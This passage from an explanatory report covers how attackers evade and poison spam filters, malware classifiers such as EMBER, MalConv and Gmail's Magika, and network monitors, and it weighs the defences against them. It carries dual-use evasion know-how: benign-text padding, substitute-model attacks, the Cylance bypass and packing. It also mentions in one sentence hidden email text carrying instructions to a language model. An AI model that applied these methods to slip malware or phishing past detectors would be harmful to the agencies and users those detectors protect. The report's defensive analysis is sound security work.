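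The experiment assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew every weight in the filter, which is seldom true. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for many rounds, but the sides never reached a stable outcome. When spammers overused a word, the filter came to associate it with spam, so they dropped it, and after another round the filter treated the word as innocent again. Unlike ordinary drift, which would happen whatever filter an agency used, these changes in spam are a response to the filter.

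### How many words does it take?

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek examined how well a spammer could do without knowing a filter's weights. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labeled by Hotmail volunteers. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them all together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table shows how many well-chosen words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

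| What the spammer had to go on | Words to defeat naive Bayes | Words to defeat maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections of spam and ordinary text | 112 | 149 |
| Responses to 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Responses to 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. To get past the filter, a spammer needed words that were common in ordinary writing and rare in spam.

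On unaltered mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, but it was much easier to defeat once the spammer could send test messages. An agency that compared the two only on unaltered mail would have chosen the more vulnerable one. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, which is very high, although some of the apparent errors were messages that users had mislabelled. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade. Raising the threshold to protect legitimate mail also means that a spammer has to change a message less to get it through.

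Frequent retraining was the only effective defence the researchers found. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam the two filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Once retrained on examples of the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. This preliminary test assumed that someone had labelled the altered messages correctly and that the spammer had not yet found new words.

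### Poisoning SpamBayes

Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) described an early test in which poisoned training data raised a filter's false positive rate. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied the problem in more detail with SpamBayes, a free filter downloaded more than 700,000 times.

Their attack works even if the organisation labels every message correctly. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, and the organisation rightly marks them as spam. When SpamBayes next retrains, it raises the spam scores of those words, and legitimate mail that contains them begins to look like spam. The aim is to keep legitimate mail out, unlike in the earlier "overdue invoice" example, where the attacker corrupted the legitimate half of the training set to get bad mail in.

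Nelson and colleagues put a large vocabulary into each attack message. When 101 of these messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using it. But at 2% of the training set, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail combined, so an administrator who checked message sizes could have noticed them.

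A focused version of the attack blocks one message that the victim is expecting. Nelson and colleagues gave the example of a contractor who tries to keep rivals' bids from reaching a buyer by sending the buyer spam that names the rival companies, their products and their employees. In one test, the attacker added 300 messages to a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's verdict on 60% of targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

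A successful attack of this kind would look like an ordinary false positive. Nothing in the rulings on lost bids suggests that a rival caused any of the losses, but no agency is known to have looked for poisoning. The attack would probably be harder against a commercial service that learns from many customers' mail, because one sender's messages would make up a much smaller share of the training data.

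The researchers tried checking each new message before SpamBayes learned from it, to measure how much it would reduce the filter's accuracy. In a small test, the check identified every message in the broad attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because the damage appears only when the target message arrives.

### When the text is hidden or missing

Word scores are useful only if the filter processes the same words the recipient reads, but email formatting lets a sender include text that mail programs do not display. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a collection of 2.9 million phishing emails that people and companies reported between June 2025 and June 2026. The recipient sees a button offering a Social Security document, but invisible digits break up the words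 in the underlying text. A filter that doesn't remove the digits may fail to recognise the phrase. Hidden text can also carry instructions for a language model that processes the email.

In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked 386 verified phishing emails for ten ways of disguising the body of the message. Senders often combined these methods, for example by putting text into an image and also misusing the format that lets one email carry several versions of its content.

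Other phishing emails contain very little text for a filter to score. Park and colleagues found that in 79% of the emails with PDF attachments, the PDF asked the recipient to do something that the message did not mention. Almost two-thirds of the PDFs were invoices that appeared to come from a well-known company and asked the recipient to get in touch, usually by telephone. Someone who calls to dispute the charge reaches the criminals. The email needs no link for a filter to check, and a list of known phone numbers would help little, since the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that had a number.

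In an older and smaller collection, the share of phishing emails about invoices that asked for a call or other offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Park and colleagues did not test which emails had passed a filter, so their figures show where senders put the harmful content but not how often each method works.

Attackers also send links to malware instead of attaching it, so that attachment scanners have nothing to inspect, according to *Phishing*, an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods. A QR code, a square pattern that a phone camera converts into a web address, hides the link in a picture. It also moves the victim from an office computer to a phone, which the agency may not monitor.

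QR codes made up less than 0.5% of the images that Park and colleagues collected, but the FBI has issued an alert about Kimsuky, a state-backed North Korean hacking group, using them in phishing aimed at US organisations. The extra step of scanning a code may not put people off. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of phishing written by language models, cites an experiment in which people responded to QR codes about as often as to ordinary links.

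### Borrowed reputations

Filters commonly favor senders and websites with good records. The thief in the invoice example exploited this by using a familiar contractor's hijacked mailbox. Attackers can also exploit the reputation of a website or service. Some email security products replace each link in a message with one that passes through the supplier's own checking service. Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* describes emails whose links passed through a genuine address at Proofpoint, a large email security company, on the way to a fake Microsoft login page. A filter that trusts Proofpoint's address could let such a link through.

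An attack can avoid the mail filter altogether. BetaNews' *77 percent of successful email attacks impersonate trusted platforms*, which summarises a security supplier's report, describes malicious Google Calendar invitations that reach the victim through the calendar service without passing through the organisation's email gateway. Calendar entries also persist, and 38% of the invitations that Park and colleagues found attached to phishing emails combined a telephone number with a reminder that would appear on the victim's screen later.

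### What the Proofpoint scores gave away

Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of test messages because each one revealed only whether the filter had blocked it. Proofpoint's filter revealed more because it wrote numerical scores into email headers, the technical records that travel with a message, and outsiders could sometimes obtain those scores.

In 2019, researchers presented an attack that used the scores Proofpoint's classifier gave to messages. They collected these scores and trained a copy of the classifier on them. They then studied the copy to learn which words earned favourable scores, and used those findings to get messages past the live system. AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the case, which comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

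Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the problem affected every version of its main email product, but rated its severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the score shown in email headers was an intermediate one that was not used directly to block spam or at all to detect malware. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. Customers could remove the scores from the headers, or stop their systems from returning them in replies to misaddressed mail.

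These are good reasons to expect a copy to become outdated quickly, though Proofpoint published no measurement of how many altered messages its other defences would have stopped. Even with the scores removed, an attacker who has an account behind the same filter can still see which test messages arrive.

### Does phishing written by language models get through?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can reword a phishing email in seconds and produce any number of versions. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects ten phishing and spam detectors, five from researchers and five from industry. They rated each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both malicious emails missed and legitimate emails wrongly flagged. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than chance.

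Nine of the ten filters did worse on machine-written phishing than on phishing written by people. The best, a research detector called SecureNet, saw its score fall from 0.78 to 0.53. The score of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. Machine authorship may not explain the whole decline, because the human and machine messages came from different collections.

Two of their other tests isolate the cause better. In one, they tested three versions of the same 1,600 phishing messages, each reworded by a different method, and the detectors' results differed significantly between versions. In the other, they changed only the language model, not the instructions. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the messages from a DeepSeek model, while a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8%. XGBoost must also have flagged a lot of legitimate mail, since both detectors had an overall score of about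 0.20.

Phishing that got past the best industrial detector was less likely to contain urgent language or requests to log in or provide information, which helps to explain the results. A language model can remove these signs from a message and still lead the reader to the same action. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that machine-written phishing was closer in wording to legitimate email than older phishing.

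Chen and colleagues tested detectors that rely mainly on text, whereas an agency's filter can also use evidence such as the sender's history. Complete filtering products may still be vulnerable. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which rewording emails with a language model substantially reduced detection by Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint.

However, *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that a detector worked well on machine-written phishing when it cleaned up the text first. The test used only 88 emails, which the researchers selected from about 300 because many of the others were unconvincing. Chen and colleagues concluded that machine-written phishing is not always harder to detect. An agency would need to test its own filter on messages from several models, and repeat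 the test as new models appear.

### Does it persuade people?

A phishing email that gets past the filter still has to convince its reader. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared real phishing emails with ones that language models wrote using people's public social media posts. The machine-written emails scored higher on every quality measured, especially personalisation, on which the real emails scored only 8.6%. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, readers were also less suspicious of the machine-written emails.

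*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) studied which workplace details make machine-written phishing believable, but the participants knew that the messages were simulated and only said whether they would open the link. Their suspicion is only a rough guide to behaviour, since people who are busy and have had no warning may act differently.

Chen and colleagues cite Microsoft's report of click rates of up to 54% in phishing operations that used AI, compared with roughly 12% in traditional campaigns. The first figure is a maximum and the second a typical value, so the comparison probably overstates the average effect. The operations may also have differed in their targets and senders. In an older experiment in the review, people were more likely to fall for phishing written by humans than by AI. Later models write better, but few studies have measured whether people click, disclose a password or pay.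 For 2025, the FBI links more than $10.3 million in reported losses to phishing that involved language models. That is likely an undercount, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote an email.

### What sender authentication settles

Three standards work together to prevent attackers from forging an agency's address, however well the message is written. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which caught Rick Aviation's bid, checks whether the sending server is on the domain owner's list of approved servers. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a cryptographic signature to show that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) checks that the domain shown to the reader matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain owner tell receiving servers whether to deliver, quarantine or reject messages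 that fail.

The protection depends on that instruction. MITRE ATT&CK's *Email Spoofing* (2025) warns that attackers exploit domains with missing or weak policies, sometimes to impersonate journalists and academics. According to BetaNews, most organisations keep permissive policies because they fear blocking legitimate senders whose settings are wrong. The fear is reasonable, since Rick Aviation was such a sender, but permissive policies also let forged messages through.

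Faults can also arise between programs that each work as designed. In *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang studied how the components of an email system can interpret the same message differently. If a server checks one sender address and the mail program displays another, the reader may see a forged sender on a message that passed the check.

A pass identifies only the domain, so a criminal can also use a properly authenticated domain that resembles a contractor's. If the criminal has taken over the contractor's real account, the fraudulent invoice will correctly pass all three checks because it does come from the contractor's domain. The accounts clerk can check whether the bill is genuine by calling the contractor on a number already on file, not the one on the invoice.

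## How does malware get past learned detectors?

A fraudulent invoice that gets past the spam filter may carry a malicious attachment, which the attachment scanner or the security software on the clerk's computer could still catch. Both can use learned classifiers, which attackers can also try to evade. A program is harder to disguise than an email because one wrong byte can stop it from working.

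### Reading a file and watching it run

Static detection, which the Government Publishing Office's malware tool uses, examines a file without running it and is fast enough to apply to every attachment. Behavioural detection runs the file in a sandbox, or watches it run on the user's computer, and judges what it does. This can expose code hidden in the file by encryption or compression, but it is slower, and some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful inside one. *Combining Generators of Adversarial Malware Examples to Increase Evasion Rate* (Kozák and Jureček, 2023) notes that leading antivirus products use both methods, and that static detection usually comes first.

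Researchers have tested many evasion methods on two static classifiers for Windows programs, MalConv (2017) and EMBER (2018). Neither represents a current product, but they illustrate two common designs.

EMBER converts a program into 2,381 numbers. These describe, among other things, the file's size, the functions it imports from Windows, the names and sizes of its sections, the text it contains, and how often each byte value from 0 to 255 occurs. The model then applies a long series of decision trees. Each tree tests a few of the numbers, such as whether the program imports more than a certain number of functions, and adds to or subtracts from a running total. Developers call the trees "boosted" because training adds them one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

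The trees' total is a logarithm of odds, like the sum of word weights in the spam filter. Suppose a malicious program's total is 2.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.92. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) sets EMBER's threshold at 0.871, so the tool would flag this program. If the attacker adds text that moves one tree's contribution from +0.4 to −0.4, the total falls to 1.7 and the score to 0.85, and the tool no longer flags the program.

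MalConv is a neural network that takes up to two million of a file's raw bytes and learns which short patterns distinguish malware, instead of using features chosen by people. It keeps the strongest response to each pattern wherever it occurs in the file, so text in an unused part of the file can count as much as working code.

Learning from raw bytes saves developers the work of choosing features, but the network may learn the wrong thing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used 184,103 Windows files to compare MalConv with a boosted-tree model that used EMBER's features. When the legitimate programs came from familiar toolchains (the software that turns source code into a finished program), MalConv caught 99.9% of the malware with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then tested both models on legitimate programs from a Microsoft toolchain left out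 of the training data. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv flagged 29.9% of them, compared with 0.09% of programs from familiar toolchains. Any threshold high enough to cut that rate to 1% would have missed all the malware, whereas the boosted trees still caught 99.2%. MalConv had partly learned to recognise toolchains, much as Drebin had learned to recognise app stores. An agency with old or custom-built software could therefore get many false positives from such a model even without an attacker.

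### A search with a constraint

Evasion can be written as a search problem. In a form adapted from Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, the attacker looks for a change δ to a program *x* such that

*s*(φ(*x* + δ)) < *t*, with δ in *S*(*x*) and Sem(*x* + δ) = Sem(*x*)

Here φ converts a file into features, *s* is the classifier's score and *t* is the threshold. *S*(*x*) is the set of changes that the file's format allows, and Sem(*x*) is what the program does when it runs. The last condition makes the problem hard, because without it the attacker could lower the score by deleting the malicious code.

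Most published methods add material the program never uses, or alter descriptive details such as names and dates. Others rewrite or repackage the code so it looks different but still does the same thing.

In some early studies, researchers ignored the constraints. They altered the list of features until the classifier's output changed, and counted that as a success without building a program that had those features. Real evasion is much harder because the features depend on one another and there is no general way to work backwards from a list of features to a program. Adding one imported function, for example, also changes the file's size, its byte counts and the size of at least one section. Kozák and Jureček describe one attack, MalGAN, that almost always evaded detection when tested on lists of imported functions but included no method for turning the altered lists back into working programs.

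Even when researchers build a real program, their changes may have broken it. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. Some copied whole pieces of legitimate apps into malicious ones, which added many unwanted features and often made it impossible to rebuild the app. Another rewrote the app's code and frequently caused it to crash. Most of the researchers had checked little more than whether an altered app would install and open. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even if its harmful part no longer works. *DroidBreaker* concluded that these weak checks had led researchers to overestimate their success considerably.

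One method compares a record of what an app does before and after it is altered, and counts only apps that behave the same. The altered apps that passed this test set off about half as many of the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal as the originals did. Working malware can therefore evade some scanners, but studies without such a test may count broken malware as successful evasion.

### What the attacker knows

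*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) classifies attackers by how much they know about the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a full copy of it. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can calculate its gradient, which shows how much the score would change if each part of the input changed slightly, and then alter the parts that affect the score most. This gradient method doesn't work directly on boosted trees, whose scores change in jumps.

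An attacker who can see only the verdicts has to use trial and error, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Many research tools automate this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different changes to the malware and learns which ones tend to succeed. This may take many attempts, which the supplier may notice.

The remaining option is to train a substitute model, find changes that fool it, and hope they also fool the real detector. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email classifier did this. But changes that fool one model often don't fool another. Košťál and Jureček describe a tool, AMG, that learned to evade EMBER 53.84% of the time. The same approach succeeded 11.41% of the time against MalConv and 2.31% on average against commercial antivirus products. A version of AMG that chose its changes at random did better against the commercial products, at 11.65%, so most of what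 the trained version had learned was probably specific to EMBER.

### How Gmail sent files to the wrong scanner

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Magika, a neural network that Gmail used every day to help identify file types. Scanning every attachment with every tool would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type, and then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika examines 1,536 bytes taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file.

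Magika identifies a file's type but doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. Google adopted it because it was more accurate than the older rules, and that accuracy let specialised scanners examine 11% more files. But if Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner may never examine it, so an attacker can get past a sophisticated scanner by fooling the simpler program that runs before it.

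The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, could carry out a white-box attack because Google had published Magika and Gmail was using the published version. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. At first they ignored whether the altered files would still open. They then repeated the attack on seven common formats, changing only bytes that could be altered without making the format invalid. The table also shows what happened when the attacker had to rely on substitutes for Magika.

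| What the attacker had | Bytes changed | Files that Magika misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's version of Magika, ignoring the file format | 5 | 90% |
| Gmail's version of Magika, keeping the format valid | 13 | 90% |
| One substitute for a privately retrained Magika | 10 | 35% |
| 512 substitutes for the version with the deployed fix | 50 | 20% |

These percentages count files that Magika misidentified, not malware that Gmail delivered. The researchers tested Gmail as a whole by sending one malicious PDF to their own account, with Google's permission. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. They also removed the ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail appeared to send any file with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file, and it opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, though recipients on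 other systems might have had to restore the ending first. The test proved that malware could get through the whole system in this way, but one file can't show how often this would happen.

The researchers first tried to protect Magika by retraining it and keeping the new version private. This helped against an attacker with one substitute model (third row). But when the attacker trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them, the attack's success rate rose almost to its original level.

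Google deployed a fix that scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the neural network processes them. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a common cipher that normally applies at least ten. Full encryption would remove the patterns that Magika needs, but a single round preserves enough of them to identify most files. An attacker can still train substitute models, but without the key these models learn from differently scrambled data, and changes that fool them seldom work against Gmail.

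The fall in the success rate matters more than the increase from 13 to 50 bytes, because most common formats have room for more than 1,000 altered bytes. The 20% figure applies only to attackers who rely on substitutes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the key, or could test enough files on Gmail, would do better.

An agency that tests its scanners one at a time could miss a weakness like this, because the PDF scanner could have had an excellent detection rate on the PDFs it received.

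### Why research models are easy to beat

Two studies from the Czech Technical University in Prague report high evasion rates against MalConv and EMBER. Hrdonka and Jureček (2026) trained MalConv to recognise malware for Linux, the operating system on many servers, in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. Their tool repeatedly altered each malicious file, checked MalConv's score and kept the best versions. After these changes, MalConv missed 67.74% of the files it had originally detected.

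Rewriting the program's instructions into equivalent ones, with no other change, never evaded detection. Adding random data worked only 3.87% of the time. Adding text typical of legitimate programs worked about as well as the full set of methods, and it mattered little where in the file the text went. Lowd and Meek had found much the same with words added to spam.

MalConv was an easy target in this test because the researchers had trained it on only 882 files, half of them legitimate. A network trained on only 441 examples of legitimate software may rely heavily on a few phrases to recognize it. Jurečková and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks were less effective against models trained on large collections. Hrdonka and Jureček's final test contained no legitimate files, so it doesn't show how many the model would have wrongly flagged at that threshold.

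Košťál and Jureček ran a much larger test, using five tools in six configurations on two collections of Windows malware. One collection was sorted by family (groups of related malware) and the other by type, such as spyware. For each file, they generally kept the version with the lowest EMBER score. Of the malware that EMBER had originally detected, 98.35% evaded detection in the first collection and 92.20% in the second.

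EMBER detected only 42.1% of the unaltered files in the first collection and 73.4% in the second, so an attacker would often have had no need to change anything. EMBER2024, a newer model trained on more recent files, detected 97.6% of the first collection, and the tools had relatively little success against it.

The researchers did not test whether the altered programs still worked. Some of the tools were unreliable. One produced the same output for different programs in almost 2,500 cases and returned about 500 files unchanged, and the researchers had to replace all of these. The same tool also backfired on about 3,000 files in the first collection, because EMBER had missed the originals but detected the altered versions.

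These studies show that attackers can easily fool a classifier that is old or was trained on few files. An agency should therefore ask a supplier when it last trained its model and on how many files. The agency can't use either percentage as an estimate for a current product.

### Poisoning a malware detector

Suppliers can respond to altered malware by retraining their classifiers on it, which helps if the new files are labelled correctly. But suppliers receive far too many files for people to check each one, so they may label new files with an existing classifier. Malware that this classifier misses then enters the training data labelled as harmless, which trains the next model to miss it too.

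Košťál and Jureček simulated this with new boosted-tree models that used EMBER's features. On the collection sorted by family, a model trained without altered files missed 26.1% of altered malware. When mislabeled altered malware made up 0.5% of the training data, the resulting model missed 92.8%. Both models had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary files, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

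The SpamBayes attack made the filter block legitimate mail, which users would soon have noticed. The attack on the malware detector might go unnoticed, because the poisoned model still handles ordinary files well. An agency could detect it only by testing the product on altered malware whose labels the agency trusts.

The rise from 26.1% to 92.8% probably exaggerates the danger to a commercial product. The first collection contained many similar files, and the model trained on it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the second. On the more varied second collection, models trained without altered files already missed 72.9% of altered malware, so poisoning could add fewer misses. The poisoned files and the test files also came from the same set of altered malware.

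EMBER2024's training and test data include 3.2 million labelled files, and 0.5% of that is 16,000. An attacker would have to get that many files into the supplier's collection and have the supplier mislabel all of them. Getting them mislabelled may be harder. When 10% or fewer of the added files had the wrong label, the extra training generally made the models better at catching altered malware.

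### What happens with commercial products

Researchers have also tested altered malware on commercial antivirus products, with widely differing results. In 2023, Kozák and Jureček combined pairs of tools, giving the second tool the files that the first had failed to disguise. They tested the altered files on nine leading products, and the best pair got 15.9% of its files through on average. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) reports much more success with an older tool, Gym-malware. Košťál and Jureček also cite figures from the developers' own tests of MalwareTotal, a 2024 tool, on two commercial products.

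| Test | Products | Average evasion rate | Results for individual products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozák and Jureček, best pair of tools | 9 | 15.9% | Up to 44.8% |
| Louthánová and colleagues, Gym-malware once | 9 | 44.11% | 19.02% to 67.23% |
| Louthánová and colleagues, Gym-malware twice | 9 | 58.35% | 29.53% to 78.19% |
| MalwareTotal's developers | 2 | Not given | 92.63% and 98.52% |

The 15.9% was therefore not an upper limit on what attackers could do, even in 2023. One likely reason for the gap is that Gym-malware can pack a program, which means compressing it into a new file that unpacks itself when it runs. Gym-malware's developers found packing the most consistently effective of their changes, and neither tool in Kozák and Jureček's best pair could do it.

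Both Prague studies used the versions of the products on VirusTotal, which may lack protections that customers have, such as behavioural detection. Kozák and Jureček did not check whether the altered malware still worked, and a product makes no error if it passes a file that can no longer do harm. Some of the products may also have detected the original files by signature, in which case any change to the file could have been enough to evade detection. The results therefore don't show how often a learned classifier was fooled.

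In their 2026 study, Košťál and Jureček tried their altered files on about 70 products on VirusTotal. Some were highly vulnerable, but most of a group of ten that the testing laboratory AV-TEST had rated highly were fairly resistant, even though the tools used to alter the files included a modified version of MalwareTotal. The choice of product therefore seems to matter a great deal, but agencies can't use these studies to choose one because the researchers withheld the products' names. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) is about inferring, byte by byte, the boundary between harmful and harmless files in commercial antivirus systems.

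A low evasion rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one version of a program to get through. Against the most resistant product in Kozák and Jureček's study, no pair of tools got more than 3.48% of its files through. If each attempt had an independent 3.48% chance, an attacker would have an 83% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. The true figure would be lower, because a product that recognises one version of a program will probably recognise similar ones.

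### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed that a single trick could defeat CylancePROTECT, a product that relied on machine learning and came from a company owned by BlackBerry. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Skylight found that Cylance's model relied heavily on text inside files and strongly favoured files containing text from one particular video game. When the researchers added text from that game to malicious programs, the product no longer detected any of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019, and it missed close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

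The tools in the previous studies search for a new disguise for each file, but once Skylight had found the list, anyone could have used it on any program without understanding the model. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, warned that even unsophisticated attackers could use the list. The notice put the reported success rate at about 85%, while Cylance's own tests had found 50%. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019) passed the warning on to users and administrators.

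Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal. BlackBerry (2019) said it affected one of the product's anti-malware components and only in certain circumstances. Within three days of Skylight's announcement, Cylance had corrected the scoring on its servers. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model so that a few features could no longer outweigh the rest. Customers' computers received the update automatically when they connected to Cylance's service, so a computer that an agency kept off the internet would have remained exposed.

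BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that a testing company, SE Labs, later tried Skylight's method and some others on the updated product, which caught every altered file. This is good evidence that the fix stopped the original method. But CERT/CC had expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough room to try something else, and the test doesn't fully settle that concern. CERT/CC advised customers to also check files with other tools, such as an email server or a network monitor, and told developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

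### What real attackers do

There is little evidence that criminals use the more mathematical methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes a study by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people from industry and could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients to evade a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group's view that simple changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are the most practical. Nasr and colleagues likewise know of very few cases in which an attacker used gradients to cause harm. The absence of known cases is weak evidence on its own, since an investigator who found malware that a scanner had missed could seldom tell how its author had chosen the changes, but criminals also have easier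 options than computing gradients.

Packing is the most common of these. Li, Ming and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* that malware authors commonly pack their programs to evade detection and often customise the packing software. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes a market in which operators sell packing services by subscription or per use and keep updating their methods. A criminal can therefore buy evasion without knowing anything about machine learning, and the seller has a commercial reason to check that the packed malware gets past current security products.

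A static detector can't directly examine a packed program's original code. It could treat packing itself as suspicious, but this would raise the false positive rate because some legitimate software is also packed. Many tools look for packing by measuring how random a file's bytes appear, but Li and colleagues note that some packers now produce files that appear less random.

The EMBER2024 collection includes 6,315 real malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected on the first scan. The attackers may have evaded the classifiers deliberately, or the malware may have been new. Either way, an agency whose scanner had the same blind spots would have let the files in.

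Packed malware has to unpack itself before it can do anything, which gives behavioural detection a chance to catch it. In 2023 Kozák and Jureček knew of no tool that could successfully generate malware to evade behavioural detectors, but *Tarallo* (2025) has since presented attacks on such detectors that use real programs. Malware must still do harm to be useful to its author, and changing what a program does without defeating its purpose is harder than adding text it never uses.

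## How do intruders hide from network monitoring?

Malware running on the clerk's computer usually has to contact its operator for instructions, and an intruder who wants the agency's records must eventually copy them out. Both leave traces on the network, so the network monitor can still catch an attack that the other four checks on the invoice missed. Intruders respond by making their traffic look ordinary or by working where no sensor records it.

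### What the monitor records

Einstein 1, the oldest part of the federal boundary monitor Einstein, has gathered connection records since 2003. These contain the addresses at both ends, the port numbers (which usually indicate the type of service), the time and the protocol, according to GAO's *Information Security*, a January 2016 audit. Einstein 2, added in 2009, compares traffic with signatures. Many commercial monitors also record how much data passed and which domain names each computer looked up.

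| Evidence | What it can reveal | What encryption leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses, ports and times | Which machine contacted which, and how regularly | All of it |
| Volume | An unusually large transfer | Nearly all of it |
| Names looked up | Contact with a domain that belongs to an attacker | All of it, unless the lookups are encrypted too |
| Contents | Malicious code, commands, stolen documents | Nothing, unless the agency decrypts the traffic |

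Encryption protects citizens' data from eavesdroppers, but it also prevents signatures from matching anything inside a message. DHS studied whether Einstein could scan encrypted traffic and decided it was not feasible, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2018). An agency can decrypt traffic at its own boundary, but the device that does this then handles everyone's traffic in readable form and becomes a target.

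Monitors also miss traffic that doesn't pass through them. A sensor at the network boundary does not record an intruder moving from a clerk's computer to a payroll server in the same building. Officials at 13 of the 23 agencies in the 2018 audit told GAO that some of their external traffic bypassed Einstein's sensors, and one agency put the share at 20%. The reasons included sensors with too little capacity, direct connections to business partners and rarely used backup lines.

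### Learning what is normal

An anomaly detector can work from the evidence that encryption leaves. Take the payroll computer from the earlier example, which sends about 50 megabytes a day. Suppose that over 30 days its average, μ, is 50 and its standard deviation, σ, is 10. (The standard deviation measures how far a typical day lies from the average.) A simple detector scores each new day's traffic *x* by its distance from the average:

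score = (*x* − μ) ÷ σ

If the threshold is 4, the detector raises an alert on any day the computer sends more than 90 megabytes. The night the computer sent four gigabytes scores about 395.

An intruder who knew this could send an extra 10 megabytes a day instead, and the same theft would take 400 days. If the computer's ordinary traffic follows a bell curve, the daily total would exceed 90 megabytes on about one day in 740, so the intruder would have a 58% chance of finishing without an alert. The detector would still help, because the intruder would have to stay hidden for more than a year.

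Real traffic seldom follows a bell curve. If the computer sends 300 megabytes at the end of each month, when staff are paid, that day scores 25 and causes a false positive. The developer could include such a day in the 30-day learning period, but this would raise the average to 58 megabytes and the standard deviation to about 46, which would raise the alert level from 90 megabytes to about 242. The intruder could then take far more each day without causing an alert. A separate baseline for the end of the month would avoid this, if someone knew it was needed.

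Commercial detectors combine many such measures, including the number of new addresses a computer contacts and the hours it is active. An intruder who stays below the volume limit may still stand out by sending data to an address that no machine in the agency has contacted before.

### Sommer and Paxson's objection

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but few organisations relied on them. Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is good at finding items that resemble its training examples, as a spam filter does, whereas a detector of new attacks has to find items that resemble nothing it has learned. Developers who train a detector only on normal traffic and treat everything else as hostile assume a "closed world", in which the training data contains every kind of normal activity, but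 networks don't meet that assumption.

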